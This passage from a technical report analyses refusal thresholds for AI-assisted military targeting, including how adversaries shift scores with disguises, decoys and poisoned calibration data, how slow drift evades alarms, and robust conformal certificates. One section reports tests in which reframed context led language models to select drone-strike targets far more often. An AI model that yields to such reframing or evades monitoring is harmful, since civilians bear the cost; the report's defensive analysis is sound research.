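The system also measured how unfamiliar each input looked and could switch to a stricter threshold for unfamiliar ones, but this changed little. Using the stricter of two certified thresholds for every input worked better, with 3 and 2 violations, but Saeed and colleagues found this rule only after seeing the results. When they removed the correct option, so that every possible answer was wrong, the system still answered about 60% of the time. They state that no guarantee is possible for shifts the system has never seen.

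### Drift alarms and slow changes

An alarm can warn a unit that its threshold is out of date, even without verdicts on the model's decisions. *SHIFT-JEV* uses three standard statistical tests, set so that at most 5% of simulated streams without a shift trigger an alarm. One test compares how often the model predicts each label with the usual frequencies. It detected 95% to 99% of changes in the mix of labels, while the other two, based on confidence and on the inputs, missed these changes. Saeed and colleagues did not test an enemy who tries to avoid the alarms.

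Vovk and collaborators developed conformal test martingales, which limit the chance of a false alarm for as long as the system runs. For each new order, the alarm calculates the share of earlier scores that are at least as high as the new one. If the scores are exchangeable, this share is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, apart from rounding and ties. The alarm starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the shares are not evenly distributed. If nothing has changed, no betting strategy can increase the stake on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%.

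If the scores of lawful orders suddenly rise by 0.5, the best possible bets bring the stake to 100 after about 37 orders, provided the alarm has plenty of earlier scores for comparison. With the best bets, the alarm also detects an enemy who spreads the rise evenly over 10,000 orders, but the stake then takes roughly 2,200 to 3,500 orders to reach 100, depending on how much undisturbed data the alarm started with. By that point, false refusals have risen only from 5% to between 6% and 7%.

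A slow change can fail to trigger the alarm if the scores used for comparison change too. Suppose the alarm compares each score only with the latest 1,000, so that harmless seasonal changes do not trigger it. If the enemy spreads the rise over 10,000 orders, which takes ten days at 1,000 targets a day, even the best bets typically bring the stake to only about 23. The developer can prevent this by always comparing with the original calibration scores, but harmless changes will then trigger more alarms.

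Unlawful orders are still too rare for changes in them to show up quickly. If their scores fall by 0.5, even the best possible bets need more than 100,000 orders, or more than three months, to reach 100. The alarm also cannot detect tricks that leave the scores unchanged, such as putting prisoners in ordinary trucks.

Regular tests with known examples of forbidden orders avoid some of these problems. If the scores of these examples fell by 0.5, about 37 of them would be enough to raise an alarm with the best bets. The tests give immediate verdicts on refusals as well as misses, without needing evidence from the battlefield, so they can also drive the update rule. But they contain only disguises the unit already knows, so it still depends on verdicts from real strikes against new ones.

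## How an enemy can push refusals up or down

An enemy who knows that a system spares protected people and objects can disguise fuel trucks as ambulances, so that the system wrongly refuses to attack them. The enemy can also make civilians look like soldiers, so that the system attacks them and its owner takes the blame. Or the enemy can leave every vehicle as it is and change only how often the system encounters the cases it gets wrong. Dust and smoke cause the same errors by accident, but an enemy chooses the direction, size and timing of the errors.

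### Moving the scores

In the running example, lawful orders score 0 on average, unlawful orders score 3, and the threshold is 1.645. If disguises raise the scores of all lawful targets by 1, the false refusal rate rises from 5% to 25.9% (1 − Φ(0.645)). If deception instead lowers the scores of unlawful targets by 1, the missed refusal rate rises from 8.8% to 36.1% (Φ(−0.355)). The table assumes 1,000 targets a day, one of them unlawful.

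| Size of the shift | False refusals if lawful scores rise | Lawful targets wrongly refused per day | Missed refusals if unlawful scores fall | Average days between unlawful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 50 | 8.8% | 11 |
| 0.5 | 12.6% | 126 | 19.6% | 5 |
| 1 | 25.9% | 259 | 36.1% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 63.9% | 638 | 74.1% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 91.2% | 911 | 95.0% | 1.1 |

A shift of 3 is a perfect disguise, because lawful targets then score exactly as protected ones did.

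If false refusals rise to 25.9%, a commander can bring them back to 5% by raising the threshold to 2.645. But the system then fails to refuse 36.1% of unlawful orders, the same share as if the enemy had disguised the protected vehicles. An enemy that disguises trucks as ambulances therefore endangers real ambulances, even if it only wanted to protect the trucks.

An enemy usually disguises only some targets. If one lawful target in ten has a perfect disguise, the system refuses 91% of the disguised targets and 5% of the rest, so the overall false refusal rate is 13.6%. The commander sees 136 wrongful refusals a day, and 91 of them protect the vehicles the enemy most wanted to save.

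Some deceptions don't fit either error. A truck in strange camouflage may not resemble anything in the training data, military or protected. A system that needs positive identification before it attacks would abstain, while a system with only a refusal score could give the truck almost any score. Attacking a decoy, such as a dummy soldier, wastes a munition but harms nobody, so the mistake doesn't count toward either the false refusal rate or the missed refusal rate.

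### Repetition and flooding

A typical vision system gives the same image the same score every time, so an enemy who finds one error can reuse it. Suppose the system refuses every truck with a white canvas cover. Such trucks were rare in the calibration set, where the false refusal rate was 5%. If the enemy moves a fifth of its supplies in white-covered trucks, and the system still refuses 5% of the other targets, the rate rises to 24%. Each image could have come from the calibration set, so a check for unusual images would not flag any of them. No fixed threshold can prevent this if the enemy can repeat a case without limit.

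An enemy can flood the system with staged scenes. With the two cutoffs of 1.355 and 1.645, the system defers about 38 targets a day to human reviewers, whose time is limited. If the enemy stages 500 scenes a day that score between the cutoffs, that number rises to about 538. With the single threshold, 500 scenes with scores split evenly above and below 1.645 would instead add about 250 refusals and 250 attacks on nothing of value.

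Russia already floods Ukrainian air defences in this way. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes unarmed drones that carry a lens to make them look like armed Shahed drones on radar. According to media reports, they make up half of the swarms. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Ukraine has responded with interceptor drones that cost about $2,500.

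These figures show how much ammunition a defender can waste on decoys. We can learn little about AI from them, because a human crew with a radar faces the same problem. Maurin also expects decoys to lose some of their advantage, since a system trained on confirmed decoys can learn to recognize them. An enemy could still gain from the first use of each new decoy.

### Deception in Ukraine

Reports from Ukraine in 2026 describe several attempts to deceive drones, but none measures the effect on an AI system. Most document what soldiers painted or built and infer its purpose.

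The best-documented case is the paint on some Russian trucks. In late May, photographs of Ural and KAMAZ trucks with white stripes or leaf-like swirls appeared on social media. Newdick (2026) explains in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* that the paint is presumably meant to distort a truck's appearance enough that a drone's software cannot identify it with the confidence needed for an attack. In this report's terms, the paint would cause abstentions.

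Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explains in the UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the stripes make a truck look unlike the images the classifier learned from. This is a distribution shift that the enemy has caused on purpose. Humphreys expects any one pattern to work only briefly, because developers would retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped trucks. The Russians would then change the paint.

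Others doubt that the stripes work. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 report, quotes a Russian military blogger who thinks the stripes are unlikely to affect modern algorithms. In the same report, Branka Marijan of the Centre for International Governance Innovation points out that thermal cameras detect heat from engines and bodies, which the stripes do not change.

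The Ukrainian commander Mykola Kolesnyk says the paint will not stop his unit from burning the trucks (UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026)). He speaks for one side in the war, and his claim could be true even if the stripes defeated the software, because human pilots still fly the drones, according to UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), and a striped truck is more conspicuous to the human eye than a green one.

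Retraining the system to counter the enemy's paint could itself cause missed refusals. Newdick notes that developers could teach a drone to hunt for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Marijan warns that a system trained too aggressively on a pattern may flag similar things, such as the logo on a civilian vehicle. If retraining lowered the refusal scores of all striped objects by 2, for example, the system would attack 74% of protected vehicles with striped markings.

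Mannequins are a newer tactic. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) describes footage, published in November, of mannequins in military gear along roads in occupied territory, made to look like the small teams that shoot down drones. Analysts at the channel that published the footage think the mannequins are probably meant to attract drones that choose their own targets. There is no report of a drone attacking one.

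The only evidence for staged signals is a first-hand account from January 2025. Maurin, then in a Ukrainian command post near Pokrovsk, made a fake radio call from a trench that Russian forces might have taken. Two minutes later, a drone camera showed two soldiers and an apparent prisoner leaving a bunker to check the trench. The call deceived people rather than software, and Maurin states that an effect on automated classifiers has been proposed but not observed. Maurin founded a company that develops decoys, and so has a commercial interest in the idea.

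### Military trucks in civilian colours

The deception closest to the refusal problem is carrying military fuel in civilian vehicles. Euromaidan Press' *Russia bans military uniforms on fuel drivers after Ukrainian strikes burn tankers* (2026) reports a Russian order to move fuel to the front in ambulances, bread trucks and postal vans, with drivers in civilian clothes. Its source, an agent of the Ukrainian partisan network ATESH inside a Russian troop grouping, said the aim was that nobody could tell the difference from the air.

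The Insider's *First evidence emerges of Russia transporting fuel to Crimea using military trucks* supports parts of this. It describes a photograph of a military Ural truck repainted as a civilian dump truck but still carrying its black military plates. It also quotes a Ukrainian military spokesperson, Vladyslav Voloshyn, on an order for the mass use of civilian vehicles. His examples include bread trucks and vehicles for food and medicine, but not ambulances. The claim about ambulances, which matters most for a system that looks for red crosses, therefore rests on one partisan source.

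A week later, ATESH reported that troops near Henichesk were repainting military vehicles in blue, white and red and looking for civilian number plates. Litnarovych (2026), in *Russian Forces Disguise Military Vehicles as Civilian Trucks Near Crimea Supply Routes*, also quotes ATESH as saying that the trick fools no one, because a white civilian car has no reason to drive near the front. A person can draw that conclusion from the vehicle's location and route, which a refusal score computed from a single image cannot take into account.

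If the disguises work, they raise the scores of lawful targets and cause false refusals. If Ukrainian forces respond by treating civilian vehicles as suspect, they put civilians in danger. The Insider describes a video of people who appear to be civilians carrying about a ton of petrol in two passenger cars. Ruslan Leviev, who founded the research group Conflict Intelligence Team, fears that such videos could provoke strikes on any passenger car in the occupied south. In the running example, that response corresponds to raising the threshold to 2.645, at which the system attacks more than a third of the targets it should spare.

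### Tests on detectors and the SABER programme

Researchers can measure an attack on an AI system more easily than soldiers can. The Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* shows an AI detector missing a person in a patterned T-shirt for as long as the pattern is fully visible. Jingjie He's *The emerging AI battlespace* (2026) cites Adhikari and colleagues (2020) on patches that act as camouflage against aerial detection, and Du and colleagues (2022) on physical attacks against a detector for aerial images.

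Such experiments usually count how often the detector misses an object, but the effect on refusals depends on which object it misses. If it misses a truck, the system never considers an attack, which has the same result as a false refusal but does not appear in the refusal count. If it misses a red cross on the truck's roof, or a civilian standing beside the truck, the system can attack when it should have refused. The same pattern can therefore increase either error, and the detection rate alone does not show which.

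Russia began covering parked bombers with old tyres in 2023. A year later, in a remark quoted by Newdick, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to identify a plane. Moore gave no figures, but the remark is the nearest thing to official confirmation of such an effect outside the laboratory.

The US military's research agency, DARPA, treats the lack of field measurements as a problem in itself. DARPA's *SABER* describes a programme to build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. According to the agency, researchers have typically tested attacks under conditions far more controlled than a battlefield, and nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings. The security risks of AI on the battlefield therefore "remain largely unknown". The paint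 and mannequins in Ukraine don't change that assessment, because nobody has published how they affected the software.

SABER's red team is to attack autonomous ground and aerial systems that the military could field within one to three years. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) sets out a 24-month plan with a series of exercises in realistic settings. These exercises could supply the missing numbers for vision systems if the testers record false and missed refusals separately. A commander could not tell from a single score for lost performance whether an attack makes the system too cautious or too dangerous.

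The programme excludes language models. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) limits it to discriminative AI, meaning models that sort inputs into classes rather than generate text.

### Language models and stated context

In Vals AI's November 2026 tests, refusal rates on the same targeting tasks changed greatly with the context that the testers stated. Wilkins (2026), in *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers*, gives figures for two models:

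| Model | Selected at least one target, first context | Selected at least one target, changed context |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6% | 92% |

These figures only set upper limits on refusal rates, because a model can also answer that an image contains no targets. GPT-6 Astra refused at most 94% of the time in the first context and at most 8% in the second. If every response without a target was a refusal, the change equals a shift of about 3 in the running example, which is the full distance between the average lawful and the average unlawful order. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the equivalent shift is about 1.3.

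Whether the extra answers were errors depends on what the models marked, and Vals AI did not evaluate targeting accuracy or compliance with the law of war. Changing the stated context requires the ability to write to the model, whereas anyone can paint a truck. In a military system, someone with that access is more likely to be an impatient officer than the enemy, unless the enemy has captured the system or can insert text into the reports it reads.

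### Chinese writing on counter-AI warfare

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has turned this kind of deception into doctrine. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes a concept from the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, that divides an enemy's AI into three targets: data, algorithms and computing power. According to the newspaper, attacking all three together is the most reliable approach.

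Attacks on data include coatings and emitters that give a vehicle the radar, heat or visual signature of another type, and imitations of engine vibration. In a refusal system, these would change the scores. Attacks on algorithms use inputs designed to exploit a model's weaknesses, including inputs that make it search fruitlessly. Attacks on computing power range from strikes on data centres to heavy electromagnetic noise, which resembles the flood of doubtful cases described above.

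The doctrine also includes planting corrupted examples in an opponent's data, which could move the threshold instead of the scores. With 99 unlawful calibration orders and a 5% target, conformal risk control sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. Suppose the enemy adds five ordinary trucks to the set, each labeled "unlawful" and scoring 0. The set grows to 104 examples but the rule still allows only four misses, so the threshold falls to 0 and the system refuses half of all lawful orders.

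Pushing the threshold up takes more bad examples than pushing it down. If the enemy plants 100 obvious cases with very high scores, the rule allows nine misses instead of four, and the system misses 10% of genuine unlawful orders on average instead of 5%. Because five bad low-scoring examples can nearly paralyse the system, a developer should check the lowest-scoring examples in the calibration set first.

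Defense One also recounts an exercise at Zhurihe in the Gobi Desert. One side set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of troops, and the other side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting directed fire at the decoys. Firing exposed that side's positions, and exercise control ruled that it had lost more than half of its fire units. The account comes from the commander who laid the trap, and it doesn't separate the AI's mistakes from those of the officers who used it.

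The same writing treats the PLA's own AI as vulnerable. *PLA Daily* warns commanders against depending on technology and calls for exercises in which operators practise overriding bad advice. An air force drone regiment added real and fake targets to its drills in 2023. The examples in Defense One's account involve military equipment that is disguised as other military equipment or hidden. None involves false protective signs, which would raise refusal scores most directly and which the law treats very differently.

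### Ruses and perfidy

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, allows ruses of war and lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. Mannequins, striped trucks and fake radio calls all fit that list.

The same article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading the enemy to believe that the law protects someone or something, with the intent to betray that belief. A soldier who pretends to surrender and then opens fire commits perfidy, as does one who kills while posing as a civilian. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Troops Employ New Tactics Involving Civilian Disguises on Orikhiv Front* (2026) therefore describes a more serious case than the fuel deliveries. In April, Ukraine's military intelligence said that Russian troops were wearing civilian clothes to advance unnoticed by drones.

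Moving fuel in a bread van is a harder case because the van itself kills nobody. Leviev calls the repainted dump truck "definitely a war crime", and Euromaidan Press says the reported order violates Articles 37 and 38 of the protocol. But Lieber Institute's *Operation Spider Web and Instrumentalizing Civilian Objects* (2025) notes that some scholars think using civilian objects to deceive or surprise an enemy may fall completely outside the ban on perfidy. Its main example is Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, in which civilian cargo trucks carried 117 hidden drones to their launch points.

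The case against misusing marked ambulances is stronger because Article 38 forbids improper use of the red cross emblem whether or not anyone dies. Carrying fuel under the emblem therefore breaks the law even if it isn't perfidy.

A system that refuses whenever it detects a protective sign gives the enemy a reason to misuse that sign. In the running example, the system spares an ordinary fuel truck 5% of the time and a truck perfectly disguised as an ambulance 91% of the time. Paint is cheap, and the enemy needs to deceive only the camera. Human soldiers also hold fire when they see a red cross, but they can watch the vehicle and notice that it stops at a fuel depot. If every drone runs the same software, a disguise that works on one will probably work on all of them.

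The reward for disguising trucks as ambulances disappears if attackers stop trusting the sign, but then real ambulances lose their protection in practice. Suppose an area contains 100 real ambulances and 100 disguised fuel trucks that look the same. A system that attacks any vehicle more likely to be a truck than an ambulance would start attacking all of them once the enemy added one more truck, and almost half of its strikes would hit real ambulances. The law does not allow this, because attackers must do everything feasible to verify that each target is military, and if they doubt whether a normally civilian object has a military use, they must presume that it does not.

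The law does offer some answers to an enemy who abuses protection:

- A military truck in disguise remains a lawful target, and a civilian vehicle becomes one when soldiers use it for military purposes. A commander may attack either after verifying what it is, subject to the usual limits on harm to civilians nearby.
- A real ambulance that carries military fuel can lose its protection, but normally only after the enemy has ignored a warning, with a reasonable time to comply where the situation allows.
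- Courts can try people who kill through perfidy or who cause death or serious injury by misusing the emblem.

One side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians. Responding to a suspected disguise requires time, evidence or a human decision, and a drone with seconds of battery left may have none of these. A refusal at a protective sign therefore works best as a pause in which someone checks the vehicle or issues a warning. If the refusal is final, the disguise succeeds whenever the system classifies the sign as genuine.

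It is unclear how the rules apply to deception aimed only at software. *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* observes that few people have examined how patterns designed to mislead AI relate to the rules on precautions and perfidy. Suppose a pattern makes a neural network output "ambulance" but looks like random stripes to a person. Perfidy requires the deceived side to believe that a legal protection applies, but in this case no person held that belief.

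The law is just as unsettled when deception causes a missed refusal. In *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?*, Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in Britain's Royal Air Force, imagines that one state launches an AI weapon and the other state's defensive system interferes with it, redirecting it to attack civilians. He asks whether it matters that software made both decisions, and whether criminal law can sensibly apply at all.

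## Guarantees against limited tampering

Robust conformal prediction sets a threshold whose error rate holds even when an enemy alters the inputs, as long as each alteration stays within a perturbation budget, usually a maximum distance between the original image and the altered one. Almost all the evidence comes from classifiers of everyday photographs, and none comes from a system that refuses orders.

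### Why tampering breaks exchangeability

The conformal guarantee holds only if a new unlawful order is equally likely to rank anywhere among the calibration orders. If the calibration images are unaltered, the enemy can break this condition by altering the new image to push the new order into the lowest ranks.

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, attacked an ordinary conformal predictor on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Changes too small for a person to notice cut its set coverage from the intended 90% to almost zero. A refusal system that failed this way would miss almost every unlawful order that the enemy had tampered with. Such attacks typically use the network's weights to find the most harmful change, and an enemy might get the weights from a captured drone.

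### Worst-case scores

The original image, before the enemy touched it, is still exchangeable with the calibration images. Gendler and colleagues used this fact in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (2022) to restore the guarantee. For missed refusals, with 99 unlawful calibration orders and a 5% target, the method works like this:

1. For each unlawful calibration order, the developer computes the lowest score that any change within the budget could produce.
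2. The developer sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest of these 99 worst-case scores.
3. The new order's worst-case score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it falls below the threshold at most 5% of the time.
4. The score the system sees can't be lower than the worst case, so the system misses at most 5% of unlawful orders, whatever the enemy does within the budget.

Alternatively, the developer can keep the ordinary threshold and have the system account for possible tampering in the field. The system then computes the highest score that the untampered original could have had, and refuses if that score reaches the threshold. To find that score, the system has to reverse the edits allowed under the assumed limit on tampering. If the enemy can insert words into a report, for example, the system has to check versions of the report with words deleted.

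If no change within the budget can move a score by more than M, both versions amount to lowering the refusal threshold by M. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies the same rule to automatic controllers, where the scores move because the controller's own behaviour changes.

The same idea extends to conformal risk control. Angelopoulos and colleagues replace the loss on each example with the largest loss that any change within the budget could cause, then choose the threshold as usual.

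### Three ways to bound the worst case

A neural network has too many possible inputs to check each one, so the developer needs a provable bound on the worst score. The guarantee still holds if the bound is loose, but the system will be more cautious than it needs to be.

**Randomized smoothing** adds random noise to many copies of the image and combines the resulting scores. Two similar images produce largely overlapping sets of noisy copies, so a small change to the image can change the combined score only slightly. Suppose a share p of the noisy copies look unlawful, the noise has standard deviation σ, and the enemy moves the image by a distance r. The share that look unlawful will then be at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). If p is 90%, σ is 0.5 and r is 0.25, at least 78% of the copies will still look unlawful after the attack.

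This bound works for any network, but the system has to run the network many times on every image and allow for error in estimating p from a limited number of copies. Gendler and colleagues left out that allowance. When Yan and colleagues (2024) added it, the original method returned every possible label.

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski reduced the computation by recording only whether each noisy copy passes a cutoff. The bound then depends on a single number, so the developer computes it once instead of for every image. If the ordinary rule accepts a label when 60% of copies pass, the robust rule at the same r and σ accepts it at about 40%. On CIFAR-10, this took about 150 copies per image, while the best earlier method needed about 2,000 before its sets stopped growing sharply. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, the earlier method returned all 1,000 labels at a 90% target even with 2,000 copies.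 This was partly because the allowance for error had to hold for every label at once, which would matter much less for a system with two labels.

Formal verification uses a solver to calculate limits on the network's output over all inputs that a given amount of tampering could produce. It needs no random sampling, but it does need access to the network's weights. Exact limits are usually infeasible to compute, so solvers calculate looser ones. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* that the computation required grows quadratically with the number of neurons and layers. They could not run this method on ImageNet.

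**Lipschitz-bounded networks** avoid the search because, by design, their output can't change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. If that multiple is Lₙ for the network and Lₛ for the formula that turns its output into a score, an input change of size ε moves the score by at most Lₙ × Lₛ × ε. The system runs the network once and subtracts this maximum from the score.

However, the developer has to train a special network, because finding the exact multiple for an existing network is computationally intractable in general and the available estimates are very loose. Massena and colleagues' guarantee also covers only one measure of distance, the square root of the summed squared changes in pixel values.

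They compared their method with the earlier smoothing method on ImageNet, with a 90% target and a budget of 0.02:

| Method | Average labels per image | Set coverage on test images | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, 1,024 copies | 1,000 | 100% | 7.92 |
| Lipschitz-bounded network | 111 | 97.4% | 0.012 |

The second method is an improvement, since a set of all 1,000 labels is useless. But 111 candidate labels still leave a lot of doubt, and coverage of 97.4% against a target of 90% means the method is more cautious than necessary on untampered images. The tampering budget is also tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.02 is used up by changing one colour value of one pixel by about 5 steps out of 255.

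### Cheaper certificates

A drone can't spend eight seconds on each image. The method in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) needs only one noisy copy of each. It bounds how far an attack can reduce the coverage of the whole procedure, rather than bounding each score, and then calibrates to a stricter target to compensate.

To keep missed refusals at or below 5% under an attack with r equal to half of σ, the developer has to calibrate to a limit of Φ(−1.645 − 0.5), or 1.6%. In the running example, this lowers the threshold from 1.355 to 0.855 and raises false refusals from 8.8% to 19.6%, even if the added noise doesn't make the score any worse. The developer also needs at least 62 unlawful orders for calibration instead of 19.

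With a large vision model, the one-copy method processed 5,000 ImageNet images in under three minutes. A smoothing method that produced sets of similar size needed 128 copies per image and almost six hours. On CIFAR-10 at small budgets, the one-copy method also gave smaller sets than Lipschitz-bounded networks and formal verification. It has the advantage of working with any model, but the model used in that comparison was much stronger than the others, so the result doesn't show that the bound itself is better.

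In the test closest to a missed refusal, Zargarbashi and colleagues had a model mark every area of a street scene that might contain a pedestrian, and limited the share of pedestrian pixels it missed to 15%. Pedestrians took up 1.6% of the average image. The ordinary method marked 18.9% of the image, and the robust method marked 25.2% to guard against a tampering budget of only 0.06.

The guarantee averages over the random noise, so the noise must be fresh for each image. An enemy who knew it in advance could defeat the guarantee. The randomness also means that the same vehicle can get a different decision on each pass. If a protected vehicle has a 5% chance of being attacked on each of the drone's ten independent passes, the chance of at least one attack is about 40%.

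*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes a fast test for approving predictions that tampering has probably not changed. The developer runs a slow smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images, then finds a confidence cutoff at which the fast test rarely approves an image that the certificate rejected. This guarantees that, on average, for at most 5% of all inputs, the test approves a prediction that tampering has changed.

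On ImageNet, with a tampering budget of 0.14, the faster test approved 56.1% of images, compared with 70.1% for full smoothing. It needed 51 runs of the network per image instead of 2,000. At a budget of 0.5, the approval rates were 29.0% and 54.7%.

As with ordinary conformal risk control, a developer who wants to limit missed refusals would have to calibrate on unlawful orders alone.

### Auditing an ordinary threshold

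A commander might prefer to keep the ordinary threshold and use Massena and colleagues' audit to find out how much damage tampering could do. The developer takes labelled examples that weren't in the calibration set and computes each one's worst-case score at every tampering budget. The audit then gives upper and lower limits on coverage under attack. With a stated confidence, these limits hold for all budgets at once, so the commander doesn't have to guess the enemy's budget beforehand.

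A guarantee that covers all budgets at once sets a higher limit on missed refusals than one for a single budget chosen in advance. Suppose that at some budget the worst-case scores of 28 out of 322 unlawful orders fall below the threshold. For a single budget, the developer could say with 90% confidence that the missed refusal rate is at most about 11%. For all budgets, the limit is about 16%. The 16% limit includes an allowance of 1/m for m examples, which appears in the paper's detailed proof but is missing from its main theorem. The allowance is negligible with the 5,000 images used for CIFAR-10 but would be one percentage point with 100 unlawful orders.

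Massena and colleagues also found an error in two earlier guarantees of this kind. Gendler and colleagues used the same calibration data to set the threshold and to estimate how much coverage would survive an attack. Their proof relied on a result that applies to a level fixed in advance, but their level depended on the data, so the true coverage could be lower than the guaranteed figure. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski made the same mistake in 2024. In both papers, the error affects the estimate for ordinary prediction sets but not the method for building robust ones. Using a second set of examples fixes the error, but for refusals this requires finding more labelled unlawful orders.

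### Calibrating on attacked data

The developer could also attack the calibration images and use the altered images to set the threshold. If the enemy uses the same attack, the calibration and new images are exchangeable again.

Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on four image datasets with a 90% coverage target. Stronger attacks during calibration led to higher coverage later. For a given calibration attack, coverage stayed between 88% and 92% only when the later attack had a similar strength. Their theory predicts that a stronger calibration attack shifts this range of later attack strengths without widening it, but in their experiments the range also widened.

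This is much weaker than a guarantee over all changes up to a given size. Qian and Xing used a fast attack that takes a single step in the direction that most increases the network's error, and an enemy who searched longer could find a worse change of the same size. The military equivalent would be calibrating on photographs of known disguises, which is a sensible precaution against those disguises, but the error rate could be very different for a new one.

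Qian and Xing left Gendler and colleagues' smoothing method out of their comparison because it had lost coverage in a preliminary trial. In that trial, the attacker could change every pixel value by up to 8/255. On the small images used, those changes can add up to a distance of 1.7, about seven times the 0.25 in the smoothing example above. The trial doesn't contradict the smoothing guarantee unless Qian and Xing had set the method's budget that large.

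### The price in refusals

At a threshold of 1.645, the system in the running example misses 8.8% of unlawful orders. To keep this rate when the enemy can lower scores by 1, the developer has to reduce the threshold to 0.645. The system then refuses 25.9% of lawful orders instead of 5%, even if no enemy ever tampers.

| Largest change in a score | Threshold | Missed refusals under the worst attack | Missed refusals with no enemy | False refusals with no enemy | False refusals if the enemy raises lawful scores |
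|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.645 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.145 | 8.8% | 3.2% | 12.6% | 25.9% |
| 1 | 0.645 | 8.8% | 0.9% | 25.9% | 63.9% |
| 2 | −0.355 | 8.8% | 0.04% | 63.9% | 99.1% |

The last column shows the weakness of protecting against only one type of error. If the enemy raises the scores of lawful targets by 1 instead of lowering those of unlawful ones, the system refuses 63.9% of lawful orders, compared with 25.9% at the old threshold. The robust guarantee still holds because it does not cover false refusals.

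Attacks of this kind already exist for image classifiers. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (Bao, Dang and colleagues, 2025) presents one that makes prediction sets larger instead of removing the true label from them. It raises the scores of wrong labels relative to the right one, and the attacker doesn't need to know the threshold. In the paper's tests, it enlarged the sets more than existing attacks did. In a refusal system with two labels, a larger set contains both "lawful" and "unlawful", so the system defers the order to a human. An enemy could use such an attack to overwhelm the human reviewers without causing any missed refusals.

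Bao and colleagues also trained networks on images altered by their own attack, which made the sets smaller under attack. Such training can reduce the correction needed for robustness, because tampering changes the score less.

### Paint is not a small change in pixels

The guarantee depends on the enemy staying within the budget, which an enemy has no reason to do. Suppose a truck fills a square of 50 by 50 pixels and soldiers repaint half of it, changing each colour value there by 0.5. This changes the image by a distance of about 31, more than 120 times a budget of 0.25. Even turning one pixel from black to white changes the image by 1.7, which exceeds that budget.

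Researchers set small limits on how much an attacker can change an image because they wanted to study changes that people can't see. In combat, a person may not be looking, and the enemy doesn't mind if a person could spot the disguise. The guarantees apply even less well to decoys and uniforms, which change the scene in front of the camera rather than the image.

Forged reports also exceed the budget quickly. In their 2026 paper, Zargarbashi and colleagues tested a classifier that sorts news articles by topic. The budget was the number of inserted words or parts of words. Full smoothing certified 89.3% of articles against one insertion and 14.6% against five. With the test that needs less computation, 70.7% and 4.5% passed. A forged sentence saying that the civilians have left a building would usually be longer than five words.

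Robust methods depend on two further assumptions that can fail without any change to the pixels. The first is that tampering doesn't alter the right answer, which is false if the enemy hides prisoners in ordinary trucks. The second is that the enemy doesn't choose which original cases the system sees. Zargarbashi and colleagues list this second assumption among the limits of their guarantee. An enemy who sends only the kinds of vehicle that the system already misjudges stays within any limit on tampering.

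### Certificates for patches

Defenders of these methods can reply that a tampering budget need not be limited to small changes. Patch certificates hold even if the enemy changes the pixels in one region of the image by any amount, which is closer to what a sticker or a painted sign does.

Most of these certificates work by covering parts of the image with masks. The developer chooses enough masks that at least one will hide a patch of the permitted size wherever an attacker places it. If a clean image gets the same label under every pair of masks, the system can recover that label after such an attack, because one mask hides the patch and adding a second doesn't change the label.

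A system in the field can't determine whether an image is clean. If a patch has changed the label, covering the patch changes it back, so the masked versions get different labels and the older test can't certify the image. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) solves this by looking for a mask after which adding up to three more masks doesn't change the label. The certificate then means that the label is the one the clean image would have received, though that label may still be wrong.

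On ImageNet, with patches 16 pixels wide, the method achieved a certified accuracy of 35.1% on patched images, while the best earlier method certified none. A patch of that size covers only about 0.5% of a standard ImageNet picture, or a tenth of the truck in the example above, so it could represent a small painted cross but not a full coat of paint. The theory also allows only one patch, so marks on both the roof and the bonnet may fall outside it. The method also requires a lot of computation. With 36 masks, for example, there are 7,806 ways to apply up to three of them.

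*CertMask* (2025) reduces the computation so that it grows only linearly with the number of masks. It leaves video and patches of unknown size to future work, and a military drone would have to handle both.

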